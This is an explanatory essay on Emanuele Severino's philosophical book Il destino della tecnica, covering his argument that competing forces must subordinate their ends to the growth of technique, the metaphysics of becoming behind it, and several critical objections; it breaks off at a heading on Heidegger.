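# Emanuele Severino's Il destino della tecnica (1998): how technique turns from a means into the supreme end

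## The book, its author and its main terms

*Il destino della tecnica* ("The Destiny of Technique", 1998) is a book by the Italian philosopher Emanuele Severino (1929–2020). It is about technique, the science-guided power to arrange means to produce ends, and the forces that use it, including capitalism, democracy, Christianity and communism. Severino argues that to prevail over its rivals, each of these forces has to put the growth of technique ahead of its own goal. The forces that used technique as their instrument then become its instruments. The "destiny" of the title is this outcome, which Severino considers inevitable.

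Severino derives the thesis from a theory of being that he had worked out decades earlier in academic treatises, and he had already lost a university post over that theory. Taken alone, the thesis could be mistaken for sociology, especially since he illustrates it with examples from politics and economics.

### From the Catholic University to the newspapers

Severino came from Brescia, in Lombardy. He graduated at Pavia in 1950 with a thesis on Martin Heidegger and metaphysics, according to the local newspaper Bresciaoggi (2025). His teacher, Gustavo Bontadini, was a neo-scholastic, a Catholic philosopher in the tradition of the medieval schools. According to Caiano's *Ontologia e tecnica* (2024), Bontadini wanted to reform that tradition by confronting it with modern thought, above all Giovanni Gentile's idealism. He brought Severino to the Catholic University of the Sacred Heart in Milan,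 where Severino taught from 1954 to 1969.

The break began with a 1964 essay, *Ritornare a Parmenide* ("Returning to Parmenides"). The early Greek philosopher Parmenides had taught that being is and cannot not be. Severino extended this to everything that exists, however small, arguing that it neither comes from nothing nor returns to it and so is eternal. This leaves no role for a creator God. According to IHU (2020), the news service of a Brazilian Jesuit institute, Severino also called Christianity "part of the essential alienation" of the West in the essay and its 1965 postscript. The Vatican's Holy Office examined the texts and in 1970 declared them incompatible with Catholic doctrine. Its consultant Cornelio Fabro wrote that Severino attacked the principles of Christianity at the root, as perhaps no atheist or heretic had done before him. Brino (2024), in *Emanuele Severino*, likewise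 traces his removal from Milan to his radical questioning of neo-scholastic ontology, the theory of what it is to be. Severino moved to the University of Venice, where he held the chair of theoretical philosophy from 1970 to 2001. According to the obituary by Tomatis (2020), *Il ricordo del filosofo. Severino il nuovo Parmenide che scommetteva sull'eterno*, he looked back on the affair with more detachment in later years.

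This quarrel matters for the 1998 book because the book treats Christianity as a competitor on the same footing as capitalism or communism. For Severino, this followed from what he had been writing since the 1960s, though a reader who doesn't know this history might take it as a provocation.

By 1998 Severino was writing for two audiences. He wrote treatises for philosophers, such as *La struttura originaria* (1958) and *Destino della necessità* (1980), which argue step by step about being and non-being and are difficult even for specialists. He also wrote for general readers, with columns in Bresciaoggi and later in the Corriere della Sera, and many books with the Milan publisher Rizzoli that Caiano classes as popular. *Il destino della tecnica* belongs to this second group. Some of the popular books grew out of his journalism. In the preface to one of them, Severino (2017) explains that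 most of its first part consists of recent Corriere articles, rearranged, and that four further chapters come from interviews and a lecture.

The two groups of writings share one doctrine. In *La tecnica e il destino dell'uomo*, an article that compares Severino with the German philosopher Günther Anders, Tarquini notes that the writings on technique multiply from the 1970s onwards but never form a separate field, and that they treat the same question as the treatises from another side. Magris (2014), in *La questione della tecnica*, a Venice thesis comparing Severino with Peter Sloterdijk, observes that in the popular books Severino tests his ontology against news items, politicians, churchmen and even films. Magris thinks the motive is philosophical, since a doctrine that is true of everything should also apply to the daily news. That may be so, but if every news item confirms the doctrine,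 any one of them gives it little support, and readers have to go to the treatises for the proof of the underlying theory.

### Editions, dates and what scholars cite

Rizzoli published the first edition in Milan in 1998, at 267 pages, and a second edition in 2009. The Library of Congress classifies the book under technological innovation, within economic history, although Severino was a philosopher who followed Parmenides.

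Severino's *Il destino della tecnica* was first published in 1998, although a bookseller's notice for the reissue gives the year as 1988. The mistake is understandable, because much of the argument first appeared in *La tendenza fondamentale del nostro tempo* ("The Fundamental Tendency of Our Time"), which Severino published with Adelphi in 1988. That book already includes the Apparatus and the claim that the rival ideologies are giving way to it. Severino was writing during the Cold War, and he described a world under a "duumvirate" of the United States and the Soviet Union, whose power rested on their nuclear arsenals. By 1998 the Soviet Union was gone, and he could apply the same argument to markets and networks. The bookseller's notice lists the later book's themes as telematics (the joining of computers and telecommunications), mass communication, globalization and "the capitalism of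 the third millennium".

Neither the library record nor the bookseller's notice lists the chapters, so this partial outline relies on the passages that scholars cite from the 2009 edition. On page 7 Severino writes that the statement that ours is the age of technique is more rigorous and harder to contest than any thesis of science. He thinks the sciences deal in hypotheses and his own thesis does not, so he isn't offering a forecast that events could correct, and the rest of the book should be judged by that standard. Magris draws on pages 9 and 13 and on the second chapter, "La democrazia elettronica", for the account of information networks. Tarquini quotes page 34 for the contrast between the goals of the competing forces and the goal of technique. A remark about the Greeks and human nature appears on page 144.

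### Technique, the Apparatus and exclusive ends

The Italian word *tecnica* covers more than machines. In *Capitalismo senza futuro*, a later book (2012), Severino writes that people have always understood the human being, however they defined it, as a technical being, a force able to arrange means in order to realise ends. By this definition, a peasant who saves seed and a general who places his troops are already acting technically. Modern science vastly increases this power but does not change its nature. Severino makes a similar point on page 144 of the 1998 book, where he writes that the Greeks already identified man with his *téchne*, his skill in making and doing. He cites Sophocles, who in the *Antigone* calls man both *pantopóros* and *áporos*, the creature who can travel every road and who has no road of his own.

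"Technology" is therefore a poor translation. It suggests devices or the industry that makes them, for which Italian has a separate word, *tecnologia*, that Severino also uses. The difference matters in *La tendenza*, where he writes that the "ideological organization of technique" is yielding to the "technological organization of technique". Under the first, capitalism or socialism sets the purpose of technique. Under the second, the only standard is technique's own, the increase of power. Translating both words as "technology" would give "the technological organization of technology" and lose this distinction. English usage is still unsettled, and Caiano uses both "technics" and "technique" in one abstract.

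The Apparatus (*Apparato*) is what technique has become in the present. Severino defines it in *La tendenza*, in a passage Magris quotes at length. Science and technology produce instruments, but each instrument needs other systems to keep it running. When science and technology join with those systems, the result is "a single great Apparatus", the organization of all the instruments that advanced societies possess. A nuclear missile, for example, is useless without factories, trained crews, budgets and a chain of command, so a government that wants the missile must also want all of these. Severino traces the word to the Latin *ad-parare*, to make ready, and calls the Apparatus a structure that plans and the greatest capacity in human history for setting up means suited to ends.

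He then adds a claim on which much of the later argument depends. Whatever end people assign to the Apparatus from outside, he writes, it has a supreme end "in itself", which is to reproduce itself and to increase without limit its capacity to realise ends. This need not mean that a network of laboratories and power stations wishes for anything, but Severino does treat its growth as an end able to compete with the ends of capitalists and priests. His claim is therefore stronger than the milder reading, on which a system built to achieve goals of every kind will, if well run, keep extending its reach whatever goal its managers have in mind.

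Severino calls those other ends exclusive (*escludente*), meaning that each is a specific goal whose achievement rules out the goals of rivals. In the passage on page 34 that Tarquini quotes, he contrasts the economic, political, ethical and religious forces, which each aim at a specific result, with technique, which aims only at the indefinite growth of the power to achieve results. He adds that as long as those forces are in conflict, they will inevitably give up their own ends little by little. In *La potenza dell'errare*, Severino (2013) describes this reversal as an exchange of roles in which the means becomes the new end and the first end becomes a means to it.

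An example from the same 2013 book, reported by Magris, shows most clearly how strictly Severino takes "exclusive". Jesus tells his questioners to give Caesar what is Caesar's and God what is God's, and Christians have long read this as a division of territory that lets Church and state coexist. Severino asks Jesus whether Caesar may be given something that is against God. Plainly he may not, so the laws of the state may not contradict the laws of God. Severino then asks whether Caesar may be given neutral laws, which leave citizens free to live for God or against him. He answers on Jesus's behalf that Caesar may not, because that freedom is itself a way of being against God. It follows that the state must be Christian, and indeed Catholic, and so has no separate territory of its own.

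The first answer is hard to dispute. The second is much less secure, because many Christians hold that faith has no worth unless people are free to refuse it, and on that view a neutral law serves God's purpose. If they are right, the end that Christianity pursues excludes less than Severino supposes. He would presumably reply that a Christianity content with neutral laws has already begun to give up its end and become something else. That reply is consistent, but what an end excludes then depends on how Severino defines the force pursuing it, and believers may not accept his definition.

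### Electronic democracy

The second chapter illustrates these terms well. Severino starts with a familiar development, the spread of computer networks, and finds in it a process that their builders do not intend.

It rests on the principle that, to dominate, technique must know what it dominates, "otherwise it is dominated by it" (p. 9). Severino says that technique dominates the whole history of the planet, including every end that human beings have ever set themselves. As its dominion grows, technique therefore needs a larger memory of what it dominates and more effective ways to organize that memory. The most powerful of these is the network of computers and telecommunications.

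The first half of this claim is ordinary political sense, since a ruler who knows nothing of his subjects is at their mercy. The second half is odder, because it isn't obvious why anyone who wants to rule the present should need to remember every past purpose. The most likely reason is that an old purpose, such as a religion or a national cause, can lie dormant for generations and then return as a rival, and whoever has a record of it is better placed to deal with it. Even so, Severino moves quickly from storing information to knowing, and from knowing to ruling. An archive gives power only to those able to use it, and at first those users are the forces that technique is supposed to be displacing.

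Severino accepts this last point and builds on it. The powers that think they are using technique for their own ends are the first to build and occupy the network. Magris explains their motive with an argument from *La tendenza*: power exists only where people publicly recognise it. This is as true of magic and religion as it is of science. The wider the society that recognises a power, the greater that power is, so every power seeks the consent of all humanity. In earlier ages, people assented to a truth simply because they took it to be final. Now that belief in final truths has faded, each power has to keep winning recognition for itself.

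A power that seeks people's recognition must reach them, and distance is an obstacle. The powers are therefore interested in networks that abolish distance. Ideally, they would reach each individual directly, because a person alone can put up less resistance than a group. Severino calls this condition, in which the powers reach each person separately through the network, "electronic democracy". Capitalism pursues it more effectively than its rivals, and so appears to be the winner.

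Severino's claim about isolated individuals is empirical and open to doubt. A network that lets a company or a party address each person separately also lets those people find one another, and groups that could never have met in a town square have formed online. His claim requires that contact between powerful organizations and individuals outweigh contact among individuals. This may be true on balance, but it does not follow from the nature of networks.

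On page 13, Severino explains how technique turns from a means into an end. As the powers compete to send their messages, the network that carries them grows, and its growth shows everyone who uses it what technique can do. The authentic message, Severino writes, consists of what people commonly regard as a mere means of transmission. He takes this to be the deepest sense of Marshall McLuhan's line "the medium is the message", "beyond the awareness" that the Canadian media theorist may have had of it. Severino needs this reservation because McLuhan meant that a new medium, such as the railway, changes the scale and pace of human life whatever it carries. Severino turns this observation about social effects into a thesis about power, that an advertisement, a papal address and a party broadcast all advertise the network that carries them.

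If power depends on recognition, the network helps to create the power of technique as well as display it, because it spreads belief in that power to everyone it reaches. The companies, churches and parties that pay for the network are also paying for this. The argument is awkward for a book about destiny, because in *La tendenza* Severino insists that the recognition of science's dominion is itself a faith, an interpretation and an act of will, and a faith can lapse. He considers it no more a plain fact of experience than the belief that a fire sacrifice makes the sun rise. To hold that this faith will not lapse, Severino has to show that everything else people might trust in, from God to the natural law, has already lost its hold, and he relies on the theory of being in his treatises to do so.

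## Why a means becomes the end: the argument and its premises

The companies and churches that pay for the network in the chapter on electronic democracy illustrate a general argument. Severino states it briefly in the passage on page 34 of *Il destino della tecnica* about rival forces giving up their ends. He set it out more fully in a lecture at the Italian Embassy in Moscow on 11 December 1998, published in English in 2011 as *Technics, Nihilism, Truth*.

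1. Each force, such as capitalism, democracy, communism or Christianity, has an exclusive end. A capitalist world, in the lecture's example, excludes a Christian one.
2. The forces are in conflict, and each needs the Apparatus in order to prevail.
3. A force that lets its own values hold back its part of the Apparatus weakens itself against its rivals.
4. Each force must therefore put the growth of the Apparatus before its own end.
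5. The end of an action makes it the action it is, so a force that changes its end stops being itself.
6. The Apparatus has an end of its own, the unlimited growth of the capacity to realise ends, and this becomes the supreme end of humankind.

Severino only implies the fifth step in 1998, when he says that each force will have to "relinquish itself" to survive. He gives the reason in *Capitalismo senza futuro* (2012), where, as Magris reports, an action that takes on a new end becomes a different action. The whole argument also depends on the decline of belief in a binding truth, which Severino says is the only reason technique can become the highest end.

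Capitalism, democracy and the Catholic Church were on the same side in the Cold War, and Severino says in the lecture that having the Soviet Union as a common enemy kept their disagreements in the background. After it collapsed, capitalism resisted the claims of Christian solidarity and of democracy. Democracy resisted unruly markets and the churches' attempts to turn dogma into law. The Church attacked a capitalism that aims at profit instead of the common good, and a democracy that separates freedom from truth. Severino adds that even charity needs technique, because it now tries to reach the poor all over the world.

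These disagreements are real, but the parties mostly pursue them in parliaments, courts and encyclicals, where greater technical power helps little. The premise fits a conflict between two armed superpowers much better than a dispute between a bishop and a finance minister.

### Soviet socialism and its arsenal

Severino treats Soviet socialism as a case in which the means has already become the end. The Soviet Union and the capitalist countries each used science and technology to prevail over the other, but he told his Moscow audience that Marxist philosophy hampered the Soviet apparatus far more deeply than capitalism hampered its own. For Marxism to survive, the Soviet Union had to save this apparatus, which included a nuclear arsenal able to destroy the planet, and in the process it gradually gave up state socialism. In 1998, he said, the apparatus still kept Russia and the other former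 Soviet republics among the world's privileged countries despite their economic hardship, and its power had become their goal.

Severino deserves some credit for foreseeing this. According to Magris, he was already arguing in *La tendenza fondamentale del nostro tempo* (1988) that the side whose ideology put fewer limits on the Apparatus would win the contest. He read the democratization of socialism as a sign that it was betraying its own premises to avoid falling behind. The Soviet Union dissolved in 1991. But Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms were well under way by 1988, so Severino was partly describing an already obvious trend.

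There is good evidence that doctrine held Soviet technique back. In 1948, for example, the Soviet authorities condemned genetics as a bourgeois science, which set Soviet biology back by many years. It is much less clear that the leadership dropped the doctrine to save the arsenal. Gorbachev presented his reforms as a renewal of socialism, and in 1987 he signed a treaty with the United States under which both countries destroyed their land-based intermediate-range missiles. By the time Severino spoke in Moscow, Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus had handed the nuclear warheads on their soil to Russia, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the arsenal's power had become their goal. Severino could answer that a poor state gains more technical power from trade and aid than from warheads it can't maintain. That may be right, but the claim is then about power in general, and it is hard to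 say what a government could do that would count against it.

### Profit and scarcity

Severino expected capitalism, too, to become a means of technique. In the lecture he says that people now use technique to make profits, but will one day make profits to increase the power of technique. The publisher's description of Severino (2009), *Democrazia, tecnica, capitalismo*, includes democracy as well, saying that it is reduced to a means of capitalism, and capitalism to a means of technique. In an interview from the time of the Iraq war, on the Fondazione Bassetti's site, he gave the reason that technique secures the survival that capitalism believes it has to secure by itself.

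Severino gives the fullest version of the case in *Capitalismo senza futuro* (2012). In the foreword, he explains that the "decline" of capitalism need not eliminate private profit. It eliminates the will, often unspoken, to make profit the end of a group or of every society on the planet. Shops, firms and dividends could therefore survive the decline.

Magris reconstructs two pressures that are supposed to turn technique from a means into the end. The first is environmental damage. Capitalism destroys the earth in pursuing profit, so it has to make protecting the earth part of its aim or destroy itself. The second is scarcity. Nobody can sell at a profit what everyone can have for nothing, so capitalism needs goods to stay scarce, while technique, left to grow, would tend to make them abundant. Capitalists who hold technique back to preserve scarcity weaken themselves against any rival that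 doesn't, but if they let it grow, they give up profit, the end by which Severino defines capitalism.

The dilemma would be stronger if capitalism were a single agent that could decide to keep goods scarce. But each firm gains by making cheaply what its competitors sell at a high price, and no firm aims to preserve scarcity in general. Legislators sometimes do preserve it. Where copying costs almost nothing, as with software or films, patents and copyright keep goods scarce by law, so Severino is right that capitalist societies restrain technique for the sake of profit. Defenders of patents argue, however, that the profits pay for further invention. If they are even partly right, restraining technique in one place speeds up its growth in another, and a force that limits its tools doesn't always weaken itself.

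In *Tecnica, capitalismo, giustizia* (2022), ten lessons on Severino, Paolo Bettineschi locates the contradiction of capitalism between a moderate scarcity of goods, the constraints of fair competition and the will to break down every limit. A market depends on people not simply taking what they want. A firm that used every means technique offers, including sabotage and theft, would be engaged in organized crime rather than capitalism, and Bettineschi gives organized crime a separate lesson. So capitalism would have to restrain its own power even if goods were plentiful.

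Marxists have a rival explanation of the same facts. MicroMega's *Nancy Fraser oltre Marx* quotes the American philosopher Nancy Fraser on Marx's view that owners, like workers, are under a compulsion, because the endless expansion of capital is an imperative built into an impersonal system. In this account too, the means multiply until they become the end, but the means are economic. This also blurs Severino's contrast between the specific end of capitalism and the unlimited end of technique, since the accumulation of capital has no finishing point either. The two accounts lead to different predictions about an invention that would increase human power but ruin the firms that sell the present product. If Marx is right, the owners will suppress it whenever they can, whereas Severino would expect someone else to build it and overtake them.

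### What the pressure of competition proves

An invented example shows how strong this pressure can be. Suppose two rivals start with equal power. The first lets its technical power grow by 5% a year, and the second, out of loyalty to its doctrine, accepts 3%. After 20 years the first has about 2.65 times its starting power (1.05^20) and the second about 1.81 times (1.03^20), so the first is about 47% stronger. After 36 years it is about twice as strong. If a doctrine slows growth by two percentage points a year, its holders can therefore lose the contest within a lifetime.

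This gives the second rival a good reason to drop whatever keeps its growth at 3%. It doesn't show that the rival has come to want growth for its own sake, because a rival that cared only about the doctrine would have the same reason to keep up. The example also assumes that relative power settles the contest and that doctrine only slows growth. Convictions can also add to power, for instance when they lead people to work for little pay or keep fighting when outnumbered.

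The example can be read as selection, in which no one changes their mind. If the second rival stays loyal and loses, the survivors will be those who never restrained their technique. Severino describes something closer to a conversion, in which each force gives itself up to survive. Selection would lead to a similar world and would be easier to defend, since it makes no claim about what people come to want. But it would only show which forces are likely to last, and Severino says the outcome is inevitable.

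### Could rivals agree on limits?

If both rivals agreed to grow at 3%, neither would fall behind, and the second could keep its doctrine. The American and Soviet governments made a similar agreement in the missile treaty of 1987, which they backed with inspections. But such agreements can break down, and the United States left that one in 2019, accusing Russia of violating it.

Severino's later work gives several reasons to expect agreements to fail. The mildest comes from a bookseller's notice for *Il tramonto della politica*, which says the book discusses the weakness of politics at a time when cooperation between states is seriously in doubt. That describes only some decades, so it can't support a claim about destiny. A deeper reason appears in a passage from *Capitalismo senza futuro* that Magris quotes. Severino writes that conflict is inevitable because human beings have always conceived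 of each thing as in conflict with the others and with itself. Magris explains that a thing which becomes something else has to be at odds with what it was before. On this view, a treaty can at best pause a conflict.

The argument uses the word "conflict" very broadly here. A log that turns to ash may be in conflict with its earlier state in some metaphysical sense, but it doesn't follow that two governments can't keep a promise. Severino would need a further premise linking how people understand change to how they treat one another. The most natural one is that whoever believes things can be changed will try to change them at other people's expense, but that is a claim about human behaviour with many exceptions.

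His other answer is about who would enforce the limits. In *La potenza dell'errare* (2013), again as Magris quotes it, he says that anything that managed to use technique as a means would be the supreme power and therefore the authentic technique. By this reasoning, a world authority strong enough to restrain every laboratory would itself be technique. But such an authority might use its power to keep certain things from ever being built, which is a specific and exclusive end. If Severino still calls it technique, his conclusion is true by definition, and we can no longer infer from it what such an authority would do.

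Nicoletta Cusano, who directs the journal over which Severino presided, states the difficulty less absolutely. Ferro and Taddio (2022), in *Etica e tecnica nell'era digitale*, summarise her essay as arguing that ethics consists in the need to limit technique and care for what is human, and that this need conflicts with our need for technique itself. People have to face this paradox, which she connects in particular with artificial intelligence. Bettineschi raises a related worry about justice. He argues that when people hand everything over to technical production and destruction, justice too becomes the product of a manipulation, and nobody can look at it without anguish. He returns to this anguish in his last lesson, which also discusses the weak points in Severino's case. His worry would count against any agreement that depends on a shared sense of fairness, but the missile treaty didn't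 need one, since each government only had to prefer the treaty to the arms race.

### From first priority to final end

A couple saving for a house may put saving before everything else for ten years, but the house is still the reason they save. Similarly, a government could put technical growth first for as long as a contest lasts while wanting it only for the sake of socialism or of a Christian society. Severino's argument is most vulnerable where he infers a force's ultimate aim from what it must attend to first.

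Severino could reply that the contest never finishes. If house prices rose as fast as a couple's savings, the couple might save until they died, and theirs would have been a life of saving even if they always meant to buy a house. Likewise, if rivals use every gain in power to stay level with each other, they have none left for their original ends. This reply works when the race takes everything, but usually it doesn't. States that compete in arms still pay for schools and pensions, and rich churches still support monasteries. How much rivals can spare for their own ends varies, and the argument holds only if that amount falls towards zero.

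In *Capitalismo senza futuro*, as quoted by Magris, Severino adds that a means weakens and is gradually used up as it serves its end, and that this must happen for the end to stay healthy. A force that depends on its tools must therefore maintain them, which competes with using them. That is true of missiles and machines, but a carpenter who sharpens a chisel every morning hasn't made the chisel the purpose of the work. Knowledge and skill, which matter at least as much to the Apparatus as its hardware, also tend to improve with use rather than wear out.

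The Moscow lecture contains a more interesting answer that doesn't involve rivals. When people turn to a saviour, whether God or technique, they at first treat it as a means to their salvation. Then they realise that a saviour who is only their instrument shares their weakness and so can't save them. They come to identify their end with the saviour's power and want the saviour's will to prevail over their own. This is recognisable in religious devotion, where a prayer for help can turn into "thy will be done", but it is less convincing for ordinary needs. A patient wants a skilled surgeon, and may want surgery to advance, without making that advance the purpose of life. The pattern seems to require a need that no limited power could satisfy, such as the wish to escape death, and Severino thinks people do seek this kind of salvation from technique.

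### Can the Apparatus have an end?

Even if every force put technique first, technique might still have no end of its own. The Italian philosopher Umberto Galimberti thinks it has none. According to the bookshop Libreria Coletti, he says in *Psiche e techne* that technique merely functions, without aiming at anything or offering salvation. He agrees with Severino that people wrongly still see technique as a tool at their disposal, so one can accept much of Severino's diagnosis without accepting that technique has an end of its own.

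Severino can answer with his view that man is himself a technical being. The people who run the Apparatus would then share its end, once they understand themselves this way. The 2012 foreword fits this reading, since Severino says there that he is showing what peoples are destined to want. The premise then becomes a prediction about human desires, but people can want many things besides a greater capacity to get what they want.

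The answer also helps Severino explain where the reversal stops. If forces that use technique end up serving it, the Apparatus, which uses human beings as its means, ought to end up serving them. Magris explains how *Capitalismo senza futuro* avoids this conclusion. The Apparatus can't produce power without people, but it needs them only as "technical man", a role in which one individual can always replace another. Technical man already has the same aim as the Apparatus, so the means and the end don't conflict and there is nothing to reverse. But this works only if people have already become technical in this sense. Those who still live for their families or their faith remain in conflict with the Apparatus, and Severino can't assume that they will change without assuming what he wants to prove.

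It is also doubtful that the end of technique excludes nothing. A growing capacity to realise ends might serve a monastery as well as a stock exchange, but this end has opponents like any other, because some people have aims that concern capacities themselves. Someone who wants a world in which nobody can build a nuclear weapon wants a certain power not to exist, and the unlimited growth of power rules that out.

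Tarquini points to an ambiguity in the word "technique" that affects the whole argument. In a weak sense, technique is any arrangement of means for ends, which makes everything people do technical more or less by definition. In a strong sense, it is the system of industrial, mechanical and electronic products, and whether parts of life remain outside that system is an open question. Severino uses the weak sense when he claims that man is technical, but his claim that every force has to serve the Apparatus requires the strong sense. For example, a monk who arranges his day around prayer is fitting means to an end, but that doesn't mean he serves the industrial system.

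### Anders and the cause of the reversal

Before Severino, Günther Anders described such a reversal in the first volume of *Die Antiquiertheit des Menschen* ("The Obsolescence of Man", 1956). He wrote that means and ends had exchanged roles and that making means had become the purpose of our existence. As Tarquini reports, Anders thought that anything people could not use as a means was losing its value, including knowledge pursued for its own sake. He also held that technique, once the servant of science, had become its master, and that the political differences between East and West had become secondary. The talk of destiny also has a precedent in Anders. Astone's *Sulla tecnica* (2015) quotes the three lines that Anders placed at the head of some essays written in 1978. The lines name our destiny as politics in 1815, economics in 1845 and technique in 1945.

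Anders and Severino differ over the cause, which Anders finds in machines. He argues that no device exists by itself, because each one meets the needs of other devices and creates a need for new ones, until they form a world that people can no longer treat as a means. He dates the break to the introduction of machines, since people could still use their earlier tools freely. Severino thinks the reversal is much older. He writes in *Capitalismo senza futuro* that it is inevitable because all the forces that use means are in conflict, including those that don't use modern technique. A medieval king who taxed his peasants to pay for cavalry was already under the same pressure.

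Severino explains why people who sincerely hold other ends keep contributing to the technical system, while Anders mostly describes it. In Severino's account, they do so because they are in conflict with rivals who do the same. A lasting agreement among the great powers would therefore weaken his argument more than Anders's, because it would remove the pressure of conflict but leave machines as dependent on one another as before.

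## Why no truth can set limits to technique, and what follows its rule

Competition pushes a force to give up its end only if its followers would rather change than lose, and some people would rather lose. Early Christians died rather than sacrifice to the Roman gods, and a church certain of its faith could let its rivals have the better weapons and leave the outcome to God. Severino recognizes this, so in the Moscow lecture he makes the reversal depend on the decline of binding truth. He says technique remains a means as long as people believe in such a truth and try to live by it. Truth itself can't become a means, because people change or replace a means to suit its end, and anything they could change in this way would not be truth.

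### Episteme, immutables and becoming

Severino calls this binding truth *episteme*, the Greek word for knowledge. He derives it from *epi*, "upon", and *histasthai*, "to stand", and takes it to mean knowledge that stands over everything and that nobody can dispute. It applies to what exists, what no longer exists and what doesn't exist yet. The immutables are the eternal things that Western thinkers affirmed in its name, such as God and natural law. Severino thinks science also belonged to the episteme from Galileo until the nineteenth century, while scientists still expected to find final laws.

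The immutables were meant to make becoming bearable. Severino uses "becoming" to mean not just change but the passage of things out of nothing and back into nothing. He traces this idea to the Greeks, above all to Plato, who describes the things of this world in the *Republic* as wavering between being and not being, and defines production in the *Symposium* as any cause that brings something from not being into being. Tarquini (2025), in *Platone e la storia dell'Occidente nell'interpretazione di Heidegger e Severino*, shows how important the second passage is to Severino. Technique is the plan to control the making and destroying of everything, and someone can form that plan if they think that a table was nothing before the carpenter made it and can be nothing again.

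The same idea is also frightening because it applies to people as well as tables. An eternal order offered protection, because those who knew it could foresee to some extent what would come out of nothing. Severino calls this order the West's first great remedy and modern technique the second.

### The argument against eternal laws

In Severino's view, the first remedy, an eternal law, ruled out the becoming it was supposed to make bearable. On the Western understanding of becoming, a child who will be born in a hundred years is now nothing at all. But if an eternal law exists, the child is already subject to it, so something about the child is already settled. The future is then not really nothing, the birth will only unfold what the law already contained, and becoming is an appearance. Since the West takes becoming to be the most evident thing there is, it has to reject every eternal law.

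Severino credits the poet Giacomo Leopardi, Friedrich Nietzsche and Giovanni Gentile above all with seeing this. Leopardi saw that everything can be annihilated, including any truth that claims to be eternal. Nietzsche announced the death of God. Antonello (2023), in *Abitare il tempo della tecnica*, explains that Severino reads Nietzsche's eternal return, the doctrine that everything recurs endlessly, as an attack on the last immutable, the past. If the will can want the past to return, the past no longer limits it. Gentile held that reality exists only in the act of thinking, because a reality complete before anyone thought of it would leave thought nothing to create. Severino considers Gentile's version the most rigorous, but he thinks neither Nietzsche nor Gentile made the underlying reason fully clear. The argument about the unborn child is therefore partly Severino's own reconstruction.

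Severino finds an early sign of this outcome in the sophists, the professional teachers of fifth-century Greece. On page 55 of *Il destino della tecnica*, in a passage that Magris quotes, he writes that they saw reality as a continual flow in which irreconcilable forces collide. The strongest force, the technical one, prevails because it is the most intelligent.

The argument's weak point is that it counts as evident something people don't observe. They see things begin and end, but not that things begin free of every law. A law that all bodies attract one another doesn't determine which bodies will exist, and a law against murder doesn't determine whether anyone will commit one. Severino would answer that even such laws rule some things out in advance, and so imply that what is still nothing can obey them. That follows only if becoming has to be completely unconstrained, and nobody has observed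 that it is.

There is also a problem of self-reference, because the claim that no eternal law can ever hold seems to be an eternal law itself, and it binds things that don't exist yet. Antonello quotes a reply by Leonardo Messinese, another interpreter of Severino, that becoming is the one true immutable and that removing it would only bring back the traditional immutables. This explains why the exception is needed. But if one permanent law can govern what is still nothing without abolishing becoming, it isn't clear why a second one couldn't.

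### Why moral limits lose their force

People who want to restrain technique usually appeal to something it must not violate, such as human dignity. Magris mentions objections to eugenics and to intrusive information systems. Severino answers that these critics share the belief that makes technique possible, namely that things come from nothing and can return to it. Anyone who holds this belief consistently has no eternal law to appeal to. In the lecture he asks why people should not do what they can do, and says that no answer exists within this belief in becoming.

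Technique can still be limited even if no truth can set the limits. A parliament can ban a weapon without believing that the ban rests on a final truth, and Gianni Vattimo took the loss of final truths as a reason for less violence. Severino would say that such a ban lasts only as long as some power enforces it, because a force without truth is worth only as much as its ability to prevail. Whether limits hold would then depend on the competition between rivals, where restraint is difficult but not impossible.

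Severino also claims that the collapse of the episteme makes totalitarianism unthinkable, since no one can claim to impose the truth any longer. Gentile, however, served as Mussolini's education minister and helped write the official doctrine of fascism. Perhaps he failed to draw the right conclusion from his own philosophy, but his case shows that someone can give up eternal truths and still support an absolute state.

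Another difficulty is that people can go on believing what philosophy has refuted. The martyr who prefers defeat needs only to believe, and a proof by Gentile that he has never read won't change his mind. Magris reports that for Severino the reversal can't be completed, however advanced the machinery, until technique "listens" to this philosophy and learns that nothing may limit it. Presumably this means that the people who run the Apparatus must come to think this way. Severino grants that Christianity seems to be growing stronger, but compares the old truth to a large dead leaf still hanging from its branch. The comparison assumes that people must sooner or later stop believing what has been refuted, and his argument depends on that assumption.

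### Man as a technical being

A second reply to critics who call technique inhuman is that, if man is a technical being, as Severino thinks the West has always held, technique only does on a larger scale what man does anyway. On this view, the immutables held back both man and his tools. When the immutables fall, man is free to extend his power without limit, and so technique fulfils the Western idea of man. Severino uses Sophocles's words *pantopóros* and *áporos* to make this point on page 144 of the 1998 book, arguing that a creature with no road laid down for it is free to take every road.

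The passage from the *Antigone* supports Severino less than the two words suggest. Most editors put a stop between them, so that the second belongs to a statement that man meets nothing in the future without resources, except death. The chorus then praises the citizen who honours the laws of the land and the justice of the gods, and condemns the one who uses his skill recklessly. Sophocles therefore admired human skill but placed it under a law. Severino could accept this, since he thinks the Greeks believed in both becoming and the immutables, but it means that limits were as much a part of the Greek idea of man as skill was.

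According to Tarquini, Severino thinks that man is in truth the place where the eternity of being appears, and that man mistakenly believes himself to be a technical being.

### Wood, ash and the eternity of every being

Severino accepts the argument against eternal laws as valid for anyone who believes in becoming, but he rejects that belief. His main example in the Moscow lecture is burning wood. People say that the wood becomes ash. If so, then when the fire is out, the wood is ash, which is something other than itself. But nothing can be other than itself. One could reply that only the ash exists when the fire is out, so nothing is both wood and ash. Severino answers that people mean the wood itself has turned into ash, not just that some ash has begun to exist.

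Severino argues that the Greeks made the contradiction worse by bringing in nothingness. They thought that the specific form of the wood must become nothing for the ash to come about. There would then be a time at which the wood, which is something, is nothing. Hardly anyone objects to this, though everyone rejects a time at which a circle is square. Severino calls the belief that beings are nothing "nihilism", which makes a devout Christian who thinks God made the world out of nothing as much a nihilist as Nietzsche.

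Severino argues that becoming itself depends on the principle of non-contradiction, against anyone who might accept the contradiction by citing Hegel's criticism of that principle. The wood can become ash only if it is not ash at the start. In his academic work he adds an argument adapted from Aristotle, the *élenchos* (refutation). As Magris explains it, anyone who denies that being is opposed to not being wants the denial to be a denial and not its opposite, and so relies on the opposition they reject.

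According to Severino, people see unlit wood, then burning wood, then glowing wood, then ash. Nobody sees the wood turn into nothing, because what is nothing can't appear. Just as the sun goes on shining after it sets, the wood and every moment of the fire are eternal and only pass out of view. Becoming, for him, is therefore the appearing and disappearing of eternal things.

Severino departs from Parmenides by making each thing eternal, down to the individual flame. Parmenides held that Being is eternal and treated the many changing things as illusion. Cabella (2020), in *Sul fondamento*, mentions a common opinion that Severino merely revived Parmenides. Cabella also stresses Severino's claim that the belief in becoming comes from the human will to dominate the world, and that experience doesn't establish it.

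### The comparison with Heidegger

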